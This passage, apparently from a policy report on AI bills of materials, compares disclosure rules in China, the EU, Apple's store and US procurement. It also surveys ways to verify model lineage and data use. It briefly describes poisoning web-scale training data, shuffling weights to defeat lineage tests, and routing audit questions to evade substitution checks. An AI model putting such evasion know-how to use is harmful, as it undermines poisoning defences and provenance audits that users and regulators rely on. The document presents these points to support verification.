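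Companies that send data through an API get stronger promises. OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data by default in March 2023, and its standard terms in 2025 allowed it to keep logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic's commercial terms also ruled out training on customers' content. Under the Gemini API terms, Google didn't use paying customers' text to improve its products, but it could use text from the free tier, and human reviewers could read that text.

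Whether the chat model's developer trains on the law-firm user's transcripts may therefore depend on the type of account. If the app maker has a paid account, the developer probably won't train on them. If the app maker uses a free tier, or the user pastes a transcript into a consumer chatbot, the developer might. An AIBOM that gave only the model's name and version would be the same for both kinds of account.

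A court can also override a retention promise. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including many from API customers. The order applied to new chats until that September. An app maker that had written "kept for 30 days" in its bill of materials would have been wrong for several months through no fault of its own.

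### Why developers withhold training data, and the replies

Developers who object to disclosure usually cite trade secrets. In its lawsuit, xAI says that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On appeal, it added that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what data to collect. The argument has some merit, because competitors can buy similar chips and read the same research, which makes the choice of data one of the main things that can set a model apart.

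California answers that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted material as its own proprietary information. The constitutional dispute is about how closely a court should examine the law. xAI wants the strictest test for compelled speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page summarises the opposing argument that a more relaxed test should apply to accurate, factual disclosures about a commercial product.

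The trade-secret argument is strongest for the exact mixture of data and the methods of filtering it, and the EU template doesn't require companies to publish the mixture. Regulators can ask for more detail in confidence. The argument is much weaker for whether a company trains on its users' input, since a rival learns almost nothing from a "yes". California's law is easier to defend in court when the summaries are more general, but people also learn less from them.

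A second reason is the risk of copyright suits. IBM notes that companies that gathered data haphazardly may fear that disclosure would lead to lawsuits. This fear doesn't justify their silence, because one purpose of the EU summary is to help rights holders enforce their rights. Companies that keep their data secret can still be sued, and a court can then order much more detailed disclosure. Even then, the list a company provides may be incomplete. In one copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge called the idea that it had used only nine "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

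The third reason is security, since an attacker who knows where a developer gets its data could plant something harmful there. Carlini and colleagues showed that such an attack is feasible in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some of the web addresses in public image datasets had expired, so anyone could buy them and change the pictures. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M.

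This is a good argument against publishing a complete list of addresses while a developer is still downloading from them. It's less convincing as an argument against publishing the top 10% of domains, because most of them belong to large, active websites and are unlikely to expire. Carlini and colleagues also proposed publishing a hash of each image with the dataset as one defence, so that anyone who downloads the image later can detect a change.

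## Which rules already make apps name the models they use?

A developer's training summary is only useful to people who know that their app uses that developer's model. China comes closest to guaranteeing that users know, because apps that offer generative AI to the public there must show them the model's name. Apple, the European Union and US government buyers also require disclosures from app makers, but these usually name the company that receives the data rather than the model, and sometimes go only to a customer or a regulator.

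### Filing and registration in China

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not tools a company uses only internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, its provider must complete one of two procedures.

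Models go through a procedure called filing. The company that runs the model sends documents to the provincial internet regulator, which passes them to the national one. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, describes how this worked in 2024, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers. The documents included a safety self-assessment, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Companies also gave officials test accounts, and might have to fine-tune a model several times before the officials were satisfied. Everyone interviewed agreed that officials cared most about keeping forbidden content out of the model's answers.

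Registration is for apps that directly call a model someone has already filed. A local office handles it, and the app receives a launch number instead of a filing number. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists largely the same information for registration and filing, including details of training data and the privacy policy, but a company that registers an app doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. 朱 and 吕 (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？*, a commentary for the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, that the regulator wants to know both who supplies a model and which apps reach the public through it.

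China's rule on naming models appears in periodic notices from the Cyberspace Administration of China, most recently *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An app that is already live should show which filed or registered services it uses, including the model's name and its filing or launch number, in a prominent place or on its product page. The Guangzhou guide is weaker, as it says companies "may" display the number.

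The number of registered apps has more than doubled in 2026, from 435 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) to 955 as of October 31, according to the regulator's November notice. It was 481 by the end of February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 598 at the end of June (Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). Local offices registered 68 apps in May and June and 224 in September and October. The November notice also reports 1,245 filed model services.

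If the meeting-notes app launched in China, its two models might need different procedures. The chat feature would qualify for registration if the chat model's developer had filed the model. The summariser is harder to classify because the app maker changed the weights and ships them itself. Sabio, in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, expects a company that fine-tunes a model's weights to need a full filing, even if it trained only a LoRA adapter. AppInChina, which published the guide, sells help with these procedures. But 朱 and 吕 point out that no public rule fixes how much fine-tuning triggers a filing, and they would also consider whether the model's abilities had substantially changed and whether the company controls it independently.

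A full filing involves extensive evidence about training data, so the app maker might have to tell Chinese regulators where its fine-tuning set came from. But it might avoid both Chinese procedures by selling only to businesses, since Sabio advises that closed business services must be assessed case by case.

### What the label tells a user

The number on the label works somewhat like a component identifier in an SBOM. A user can look it up in the regulator's public list and find the filing company and its province. The number is better than a brand name alone because one company may have several models under separate filings, and the filed name may be a technical one that customers have never seen.

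But the number probably doesn't identify a version. Sabio tells app makers to check whether the exact version they are buying is the one the developer filed, and whether the filing is still current after an update. More than 1,100 services were on the list at the start of September 2026, but only one service changed its filing information in September and October. Some of the developers must have updated their models in that time. A developer could presumably put a new model behind an old name, as Google did with Gemini, without the label changing.

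A label can also leave out the upstream model. On July 15, 2026, the regulator announced that seven phone companies' AI services had completed filing, including one called "Apple Intelligence". *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (陈, 张 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba is integrating its Qwen model into that service, and that Apple is also working with Baidu, according to people familiar with the matter. An iPhone owner who saw only the filed name would not learn that either company was involved. An app that called such a service could follow the display rule without naming the company that supplies the model.

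The required label doesn't cover what data the model was trained on, or whether anyone keeps the user's text or trains on it. Regulators collect much of this information privately. According to Sabio, a typical registration includes a description of the app's data flows, its contract with the model's developer and its privacy policy, but the review normally doesn't re-examine the foundation model's own training data. The app's users see the privacy policy and the label.

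### Do Chinese apps comply?

There is little direct evidence of how many apps display the model's name, because the regulator counts only how many have registered. There is more evidence on whether apps register. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that added a filed model to its product and assumed that the developer's filing was enough. Local inspectors told the company to file or register.

MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that the campaign began on April 30, 2026, with missing model filings among its first targets. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That is over 20 times the number of apps then on the register. The 14,000 include products with other faults, such as unlabelled AI-generated content, and many may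 not have needed to register. Still, the register could easily be missing most of the apps that belong on it.

App stores may prove more effective than inspections. Huawei has added a check for generative AI filings to its app store's review, and in November 2025 Shanghai's regulator had local stores remove 54 noncompliant apps, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). A store can require registration before an app reaches customers, much as the US Food and Drug Administration can require an SBOM before a medical device does.

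None of this shows that officials enforce the display rule itself. In September 2026 the regulator published ten typical enforcement cases, reprinted in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), and none concerned a missing model name. In one case, a company in Jiangsu got a warning because its two websites relayed several companies' models to the public without a safety assessment. In another, officials ordered a mini-program from Sichuan offline because, among other things, it didn't mark its output as AI-generated.

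### Apple's rule on third-party AI

Apple also sets rules for other companies' apps, and these apply almost everywhere it has an App Store. In November 2025 it revised guideline 5.1.2(i) of its App Review Guidelines to mention AI. An app must clearly disclose where it will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get the user's explicit permission first. Apple already restricted sharing personal data without permission, so the change mostly clarified that a model provider counts as a third party.

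Under this rule, the meeting-notes app must ask the user before it sends the first transcript to the chat model's developer. A sentence deep in the privacy policy would be a weak way to get "explicit" permission. The rule doesn't cover the summariser, which runs on the user's laptop and sends nothing to the company that made its parent model. The rule also doesn't apply if the user downloads the app from the app maker's website instead of Apple's store.

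The guideline doesn't require the app to name the model, and it isn't entirely clear whether "where" requires a company's name or allows a phrase such as "our AI partners". Developers have posted rejection notices online in which Apple's reviewers ask who receives the data, so naming the company seems safer in practice. Even then, "OpenAI" would be enough, without the model or its version.

A neighbouring guideline, 5.1.1(i), covers more of what the law-firm user asked. It requires an app's privacy policy to list all the uses of the data it collects, explain how long the company keeps it, and confirm that third parties will protect it equally well. The app maker is making these statements about another company's behaviour, and Apple doesn't ask for the contract behind them. Neither guideline covers the data that the upstream developer originally trained on.

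Apple can reject an update or remove an app, which is a serious threat to a small company. But its yearly transparency reports group rejections into broad categories such as "legal" and "safety", so they don't show how often reviewers use the AI wording. Reviewers also can't see everything from the phone or laptop. If the app sends transcripts to its maker's own server, which then passes them on to a model, only the first step is visible there.

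### Recipients and subprocessors in European law

The rules on recipients in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have applied since 2018, much longer than Apple's. They bind the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When someone signs up for the meeting-notes app privately, the app maker is usually the controller. If a law firm buys the app, the firm is normally the controller, the app maker is its processor, and the chat model's developer is a subprocessor.

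Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from people must tell them the purposes, the storage period, and the "recipients or categories of recipients". A privacy notice can therefore sometimes list only "providers of AI services". People can learn more by asking. When a man asked Austria's postal service who had received his data, it gave him only categories, including mail-order businesses, charities and political parties. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the recipients' actual identities, unless the company couldn't identify them or could show that his request was clearly unfounded or excessive.

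So the law-firm user, or a client who spoke in one of the meetings, could ask the controller which company received the transcript and would have a right to an answer. That answer would identify the company, whereas China's label identifies the model without anyone having to ask.

Business customers get more under Article 28. The app maker can't bring in a subprocessor without the law firm's written authorisation. If the firm has given a general authorisation, the app maker must tell it about any planned change so that it can object. The app maker must also impose the same data-protection duties on the subprocessor by contract, and stays fully liable to the firm if the subprocessor breaks them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 22/2024 that controllers should have the identity of every processor and subprocessor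 readily available, however long the chain.

This is the closest existing match to an SBOM with transitive dependencies, except that the components are companies. It covers user input data well. A developer that trains on transcripts for its own purposes goes beyond the customer's instructions, so it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

A list of companies can still miss important model changes. The app maker could replace one model with another from the same developer without telling anyone, because the same company would receive the data. If the app maker runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no new company receives the data. When Zoom announced that its users could draw on models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, it wouldn't necessarily have added NVIDIA to a list of subprocessors, because a company that only publishes weights doesn't receive users' meeting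 data.

### Must an app maker check how others trained a model?

The GDPR also applies to personal data that developers use for training. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB considered whether a company can lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully. That depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. If the model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of getting anyone's data out of it is insignificant, the unlawful training doesn't by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

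Otherwise, the company that deploys the model, such as an app maker, should carry out an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer broke the law in training it. The EDPB suggests checking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough when the intended use poses greater risks to people.

It isn't clear how the maker of the meeting-notes app would do this. The card for the summariser's parent model lists only "public web data", and the chat model's developer may disclose little more. The app maker could search for rulings against either company and ask for the documentation the AI Act entitles it to. It could also test the summariser for memorised personal details, but finding none would prove little.

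The opinion guides national regulators and doesn't create a new form for companies to fill in. An app maker would have to show its assessment to a regulator that investigated, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment or give it to users. In effect, app makers have to consider upstream training data, but the EDPB has given them little power to find out about it.

### The AI Act's duties on app makers

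For ordinary chatbots, the AI Act requires only that people can tell they are dealing with an AI system, not which model it uses. The Act requires much more of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants or judge workers' performance. A tool that transcribes meetings and answers questions about them wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but it probably would if the app maker added a feature that scored employees on how they spoke in meetings.

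Under Article 25, the maker of a high-risk system must then have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, specifying the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The duty would therefore cover the summariser's parent model, even though its developer may have just put the weights online for anyone to download. It is far from clear how thousands of app makers would each get a signed agreement from such a developer.

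The Act also requires technical documentation, with the contents set out in Annex IV. The maker must describe any third-party pre-trained systems it used and how it integrated or modified them. Where relevant, the documentation must also cover the training datasets, including their provenance and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned them. This is in substance an AIBOM with lineage, and it must contain more than many of the summaries developers have published. Regulators can request it for ten years after the system goes on the market, but users have no right to see it.

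None of this is in force yet. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### US government contracts

A large customer can demand information that no law requires. The US government is a large software customer, and its current terms cover user input data more firmly than training data. In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued memo M-25-22 on buying AI. It requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. This goes further than disclosure because it restricts how vendors use the data. A vendor that resells another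 company's model can comply only if its contract with that company includes the same ban.

OMB followed in December 2025 with M-26-04, which covers large language models and carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies must obtain documents from vendors, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. They can also ask for more detail about training and about third parties' changes to the model. But Trump's order tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data, so vendors have a good argument for keeping their datasets secret.

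A month later, the same office told agencies that they needn't ask vendors for SBOMs. A federal agency that buys the meeting-notes app must now get a document about its language model, but doesn't have to ask which code libraries the app contains. The AI memo's main purpose was to check for political bias, though, so a card that satisfies it may contain little about where the training data came from.

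In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, went further and released a draft clause for comment. The clause would require contractors to disclose the AI systems they use to perform a contract. It would forbid training on government data and make the contractor responsible for its "service providers", including model developers that never signed the contract. It would also limit contractors to American AI. Contractors would find it difficult to meet that last condition without a record of which models each product was built from, since an American-branded summariser might be a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen.

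One weakness of the GSA approach is that a small app maker has too little influence over a large model developer to make it accept the government's terms. The Chinese approach avoids this because the regulator deals with the developer directly through filing, and the app maker only has to cite the result.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Is the model named? | Training data | User input data |
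|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, display rule | Makers of public AI apps | Users | Yes, by its filed name | No | No |
| China, registration | Makers of apps that call a filed model | Local regulator | Yes | Mainly the app's own data | Yes, through the privacy policy and usually a data-flow description |
| China, filing | Companies that run a model | Provincial and national regulators | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, through the privacy policy |
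| Apple's guidelines | Makers of App Store apps | Users and Apple's reviewers | No, but reviewers seem to want the company | No | Yes, for personal data |
| GDPR, recipients | Controllers | The people whose data it is | No, only the company or category | Only through separate duties on developers | Yes, with purposes and storage period |
| GDPR, subprocessors | Processors | Business customers | No, only the company | No | Yes, for personal data |
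| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Companies that deploy a model | Regulators that investigate | In the assessment | Yes, whether its use was lawful | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Makers of the system | Regulators, on request | In the technical documentation | Yes, including provenance | Very little |
| US memos M-25-22 and M-26-04 | Vendors | The agency that buys | Usually, in a model or system card | In general terms | Training on non-public data needs consent |
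| GSA draft clause | Contractors | The agency that buys | The AI system, at least | Country of origin matters, but not datasets | Bans training on government data |

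## Can anyone check whether a declaration is true?

Chinese officials test a model before they accept its filing, but the other rules, like an AIBOM, mostly depend on what companies write about themselves. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, designed an AIBOM form and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, they report that many entries relied on statements by the publisher that they could not verify. They suggest that each field also give the source of the answer and how confident the person completing the form is in it, and that this person be able to write "Undisclosed by publisher". The app maker could have used that label for the chat model's training data, where "unknown" was true but hid the developer's refusal to disclose it.

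An AIBOM contains claims about which model a product uses, what data trained it and what happens to users' data. Outsiders can test the claim about the model quite well if they have the weights, but they can rarely test the claims about data. An AIBOM also implies that nobody has tampered with it. Tampering is easy to detect, but the record may have been false from the start.

### Comparing two sets of weights

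Suppose the maker of the meeting-notes app declares that it built the summariser from a particular open-weight model. The summariser is on the user's laptop and the declared parent is on Hugging Face, so a user with some technical skill can compare the two files. The hashes won't match, because fine-tuning changed the weights. Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, but it's optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of the models there document no parent.

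A better method is to look for traces of the random weights that every model starts from. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match doesn't change the model's answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so a parent and its fine-tuned child have similar units in the same positions, unlike two models that started from different random weights.

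Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Take the same table of weights from the same layer of both models. Each row belongs to one hidden unit.
2. Measure how similar each row in the first table is to every row in the second.
3. Pair each row in the first table with one in the second, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
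4. Check whether the paired rows are in the same positions. If row i pairs with row π(i) and there are h rows, the rank correlation is

   r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

The correlation r equals 1 if every row pairs with its counterpart, and is close to 0 if the positions are unrelated. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high between independent models, and then combines the p-values from all the layers.

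The tester can choose the rate of false alarms. A tester who accepts any p-value below 0.001 as proof that two models share an ancestor will wrongly link about one in every 1,000 pairs of independent models. This rate is mathematically guaranteed, given some assumptions about how the developer trained one of the two models.

The team tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's standard number format. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as were used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. When the team compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.60.

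An app maker who wanted to hide the summariser's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that still works after a shuffle. In many models, each layer has two tables whose rows must stay in the same order. The test matches the rows of each table to those in the other model, one table at a time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also linked a model to its parent after the team had retrained the units in any one layer from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

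Neither version can detect distillation, because the student has none of the teacher's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) shows how sharp this limit is. Its lineage score runs from about 0 for unrelated models to 1 for close relatives, and in a small test with GPT-2 models the averages were:

| How the second model was made | Lineage score |
|---|---|
| Quantising the first | 0.999 |
| Merging in a LoRA adapter | 0.998 |
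| Fine-tuning | 0.980 |
| Removing 30–70% of the weights | 0.937 |
| Distillation | 0.002 |
| Independent training | 0.003 |

Bin Adil and Aamir combined several published methods in a free scanner that reads only about 2% of a typical model's file and takes about two minutes. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in their benchmark and gave no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. Merging makes lineage hard to document afterwards, but it can often be recovered. If the user supplies a list of possible parents, the scanner can estimate how much each contributed to a merged model. For Monarch-7B, it estimated proportions of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, while the model's creator had published 36%, 34% and 30%.

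Without an agreed test, a dispute can go unresolved. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of their weights. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied having derived its model from Alibaba's, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

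### Identifying a model from its answers

The chat model's weights are on its developer's servers, so a user can test only its answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) tests models with trivial requests, such as to name a random number between 1 and 100. The answers aren't random, and each model's are skewed differently. Over 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often.

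The full test has ten such requests in four languages. A checker first collects answers from a source they trust, such as the developer's own API, and then compares them with answers from the service being checked. Across 165 models, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors at the same setting. A shorter version with 240 one-word answers costs a few cents at most and has an error rate of 9.5%.

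It's harder to work out where an unfamiliar model came from. Bruckner's method put 59.5% of models in the right family, compared with 18.4% for guessing. Extensive further training can erase the signal of a model's origin. NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 49B is a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models. The study also had to exclude models that always reason before they answer, which left out many of the most capable ones.

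One result may point to an undisclosed base model. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own, but the model's answers were as similar to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from a single model typically are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation, and didn't notify the companies before publishing. Comparing 165 models produces 13,530 possible pairs, so a few close resemblances could be coincidences. The similarity is a good reason to ask Writer about the model's lineage, but it isn't enough evidence to fill in the lineage field.

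Simpler clues, such as token counts, can be much less reliable. Some services report how many tokens a prompt contains. Matching counts show that two services split text into tokens in the same way, but unrelated models can do that too. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that a test for related models based on matching counts worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On new models, the test could assess only half the pairs, and it detected only half the related ones among those.

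Developers can make their own models easier to recognise. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes instructional fingerprinting, in which the developer fine-tunes a model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt. The developer can later try the prompt on other companies' products to see whether they use the model. This protects the model's owner, but it doesn't help the law-firm user, who doesn't know the prompt.

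### Catching a provider that swaps models

A provider can also advertise one model and run another. It might do this to save money, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that it might redirect requests when the advertised model is too busy. In an earlier audit that Bruckner cites, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights.

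The problem seems worse among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited eight models at each of three resellers using LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model by comparing its replies to chosen questions with those of known models. Of the 24 services tested, 11 (46%) failed this identity check.

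Not all of these failures look like fraud. In four of them, the replies best matched another developer's model. Two resellers' "GPT-5", for instance, resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In the other seven, the best match was another model from the same developer, sometimes a newer or larger one. For example, a service sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash, a substitution unlikely to save money.

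Zhang and colleagues measured the tests' error rates by setting up six services whose true models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes. A second method, model equality testing, checks whether two services' answers come from the same statistical distribution. It wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%, probably because some substitutes answer much like the original.

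A provider that recognises the questions in these tests can cheat by sending them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Bruckner's requests are harder to recognise because a tester can keep rewording them.

The right model can also perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam where Google's own service scored 83.82%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's thinking time to save money. An AIBOM naming Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been correct but would have badly misled anyone relying on it for medical questions.

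### The Composer 2 case

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, released Composer 2. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". The word "continued" was the only hint that Cursor had started from an existing model.

That model was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by running Cursor's network traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that displays requests as they leave the computer. Fynn saw a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

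Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger wrote that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base of the next model. Another Cursor executive, Lee Robinson, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Cursor had authorised access through a hosting company, Fireworks AI.

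The discovery depended largely on luck. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Cursor could also have given the model a less revealing name. Outsiders couldn't compare weights because Cursor hadn't released them, and after so much further training, the model's answers might not have revealed which model it was built on.

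Public pressure got Cursor to disclose the base model for Composer 2, but not the training data. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later that month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base but describes the data Cursor added only as "a large code-dominated data mix". *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* again gives Kimi as the base for the next model, Composer 2.5, and lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

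### Testing for training data

Comparing models' weights reveals little about their training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random starting points, and their test correctly classified the models as independent. But if a scan shows that the summariser descends from a model whose developer published its training data, the user indirectly learns much of what the summariser was trained on.

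A checker can use membership inference to test whether a model was trained on a particular text. The method looks for texts that the model predicts unusually well. Duan and colleagues found that it usually does little better than guessing. Nathanson and colleagues included such a test in their scanning system, but they treat its results as a reason to look further, not as a certification.

Suppose the law firm tests 1,000 of its meeting transcripts on the summariser, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts. It should expect about 50 flagged transcripts even if the app maker used none of the 1,000. If 200 were flagged, that would be evidence that the app maker had used some of the transcripts, but the firm couldn't tell which.

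The firm would also find it hard to confirm that the false alarm rate is 5%. It would have to measure the rate on similar texts that the model definitely wasn't trained on. It could use meetings held after the summariser came out, but these would mention new clients, products and events, which are harder for an older model to predict. The older transcripts would then look like training data by comparison, even if the app maker had never used them. For a fair comparison, the firm would need a second summariser trained on everything except its transcripts, and only the app maker could produce that.

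The firm would have a much stronger test if it prepared in advance. It could choose one of 1,000 equally odd phrases at random, insert it into its transcripts, and later check whether the summariser assigns that phrase a higher probability than any of the other 999. A summariser that hadn't been trained on the transcripts would have a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The firm doesn't need a second model, because the unused phrases provide the comparison.

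A negative result from a test for marked phrases would prove little, because the app maker's filters might have removed the phrases, or they might have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorize them. The test also requires the model's probabilities, which the firm can get from weights on a laptop but not from hosted services that return only text. And it can't help an author whose unmarked book has been circulating online for years.

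### Following user input data

Fynn's method, traffic analysis, is the main way to check what an app does with user input. The tester installs a security certificate on their own device so that a proxy can decrypt the traffic, uses the app normally, and records which servers it contacts and what it sends them. Researchers have used similar methods to check the privacy labels of ordinary phone apps.

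A tester could check the meeting-notes app maker's claim that transcripts stay on the laptop when the summariser runs. They would need to watch for a while, because the app could save a transcript and upload it later. They could also confirm that the chat feature sends transcripts out, and might see it send information that the AIBOM omits, such as the names of the people in the meeting.

The tester can see the recipient, and perhaps the model's name, if the app contacts the chat model's developer directly. But if the app sends the transcript to its maker's own server first, neither the tester nor Apple's reviewers can see where it goes next.

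Traffic analysis can't show what a recipient does with the data. A provider that deletes a transcript after 30 days receives the same request as one that keeps it forever. The law firm could use marked phrases to look for signs of training, but an outsider has no comparable test for storage. Someone in the EU could ask on day 31 for a copy of any personal data the provider still holds, but the answer would be another statement by the provider. To verify deletion, an auditor would need access to the provider's servers, including its backups and logs.

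### Signatures and records made during training

If the AIBOM is signed, the law firm can at least check that nobody has changed it since its author signed it. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, point out that an attacker can forge an unsigned list or add a malicious component to it. A signature would expose the change. The author creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

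Hashes protect the weights in a similar way. Nathanson and colleagues altered one byte in a model file, and their system blocked it from loading because the hash no longer matched. Authors can also put each version of a bill in an append-only log, where nobody can edit or delete earlier entries. If the app maker changed "personal and confidential data" to "public data" after a lawsuit, both versions would remain visible. But if it had written "public data" from the start, the signature would be valid even though the entry was false.

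A program can make false entries harder by creating the record during training. Safronov and colleagues' TAIBOM works this way, and its signed entries give each dataset's hash, licence and time of access. Safronov and colleagues note that "trusted" in the system's name doesn't mean secure.

Dataset hashes could weaken the trade-secret argument against disclosure, because a hash reveals almost nothing about a dataset's contents and a developer could publish one without helping its rivals. If a court later ordered the developer to hand over the dataset, it could use the hash to check whether the file was the one originally recorded. A novelist couldn't search the hash for her book, but it would give her some protection against a developer that edited its data before handing it over.

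Radanliev and colleagues built a system that automatically records the software, the model and its results as a program runs. They also mention a similar framework called Atlas. When they tested their own system on a cancer-prediction model in a simulated research environment, it could reproduce 98.7% of the record. This is only modest evidence that the approach would work for training a large language model, which involves thousands of processors and far more data.

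A more basic problem is that the developer usually controls the recording program. The developer could record a clean dataset while training on another, or leave out a run. Secure hardware makes such false records harder to produce. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, compute a hash of the program and its files, and sign the result with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can then check what the machine ran without relying on the developer's word, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

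This would be especially useful for hosted models. Zhang and colleagues mention it as a way to determine whether a service is running the weights it advertises. In principle, it could also help verify declarations about user input, which are hard to check from outside. If the chat model's developer published the program that handles transcripts, experts could confirm that it doesn't store them, and the chip could confirm that the server was running that program. Any other system that could read the transcripts would need the same checks.

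Even secure hardware can't establish where a dataset came from or whether the developer had permission to use it. It can confirm that a program read a file with a certain hash, but someone still has to describe the file honestly. The hardware also helps only if developers choose to use it, and those with something to hide have the least reason to. As long as few developers offer records from such hardware, a customer can't infer much from a missing one. Developers also can't create these records for models they have already trained, such as the summariser's parent.

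## What happens when companies must report on their suppliers?

For the law firm to learn what the chat model's developer does with its transcripts, four things have to happen:

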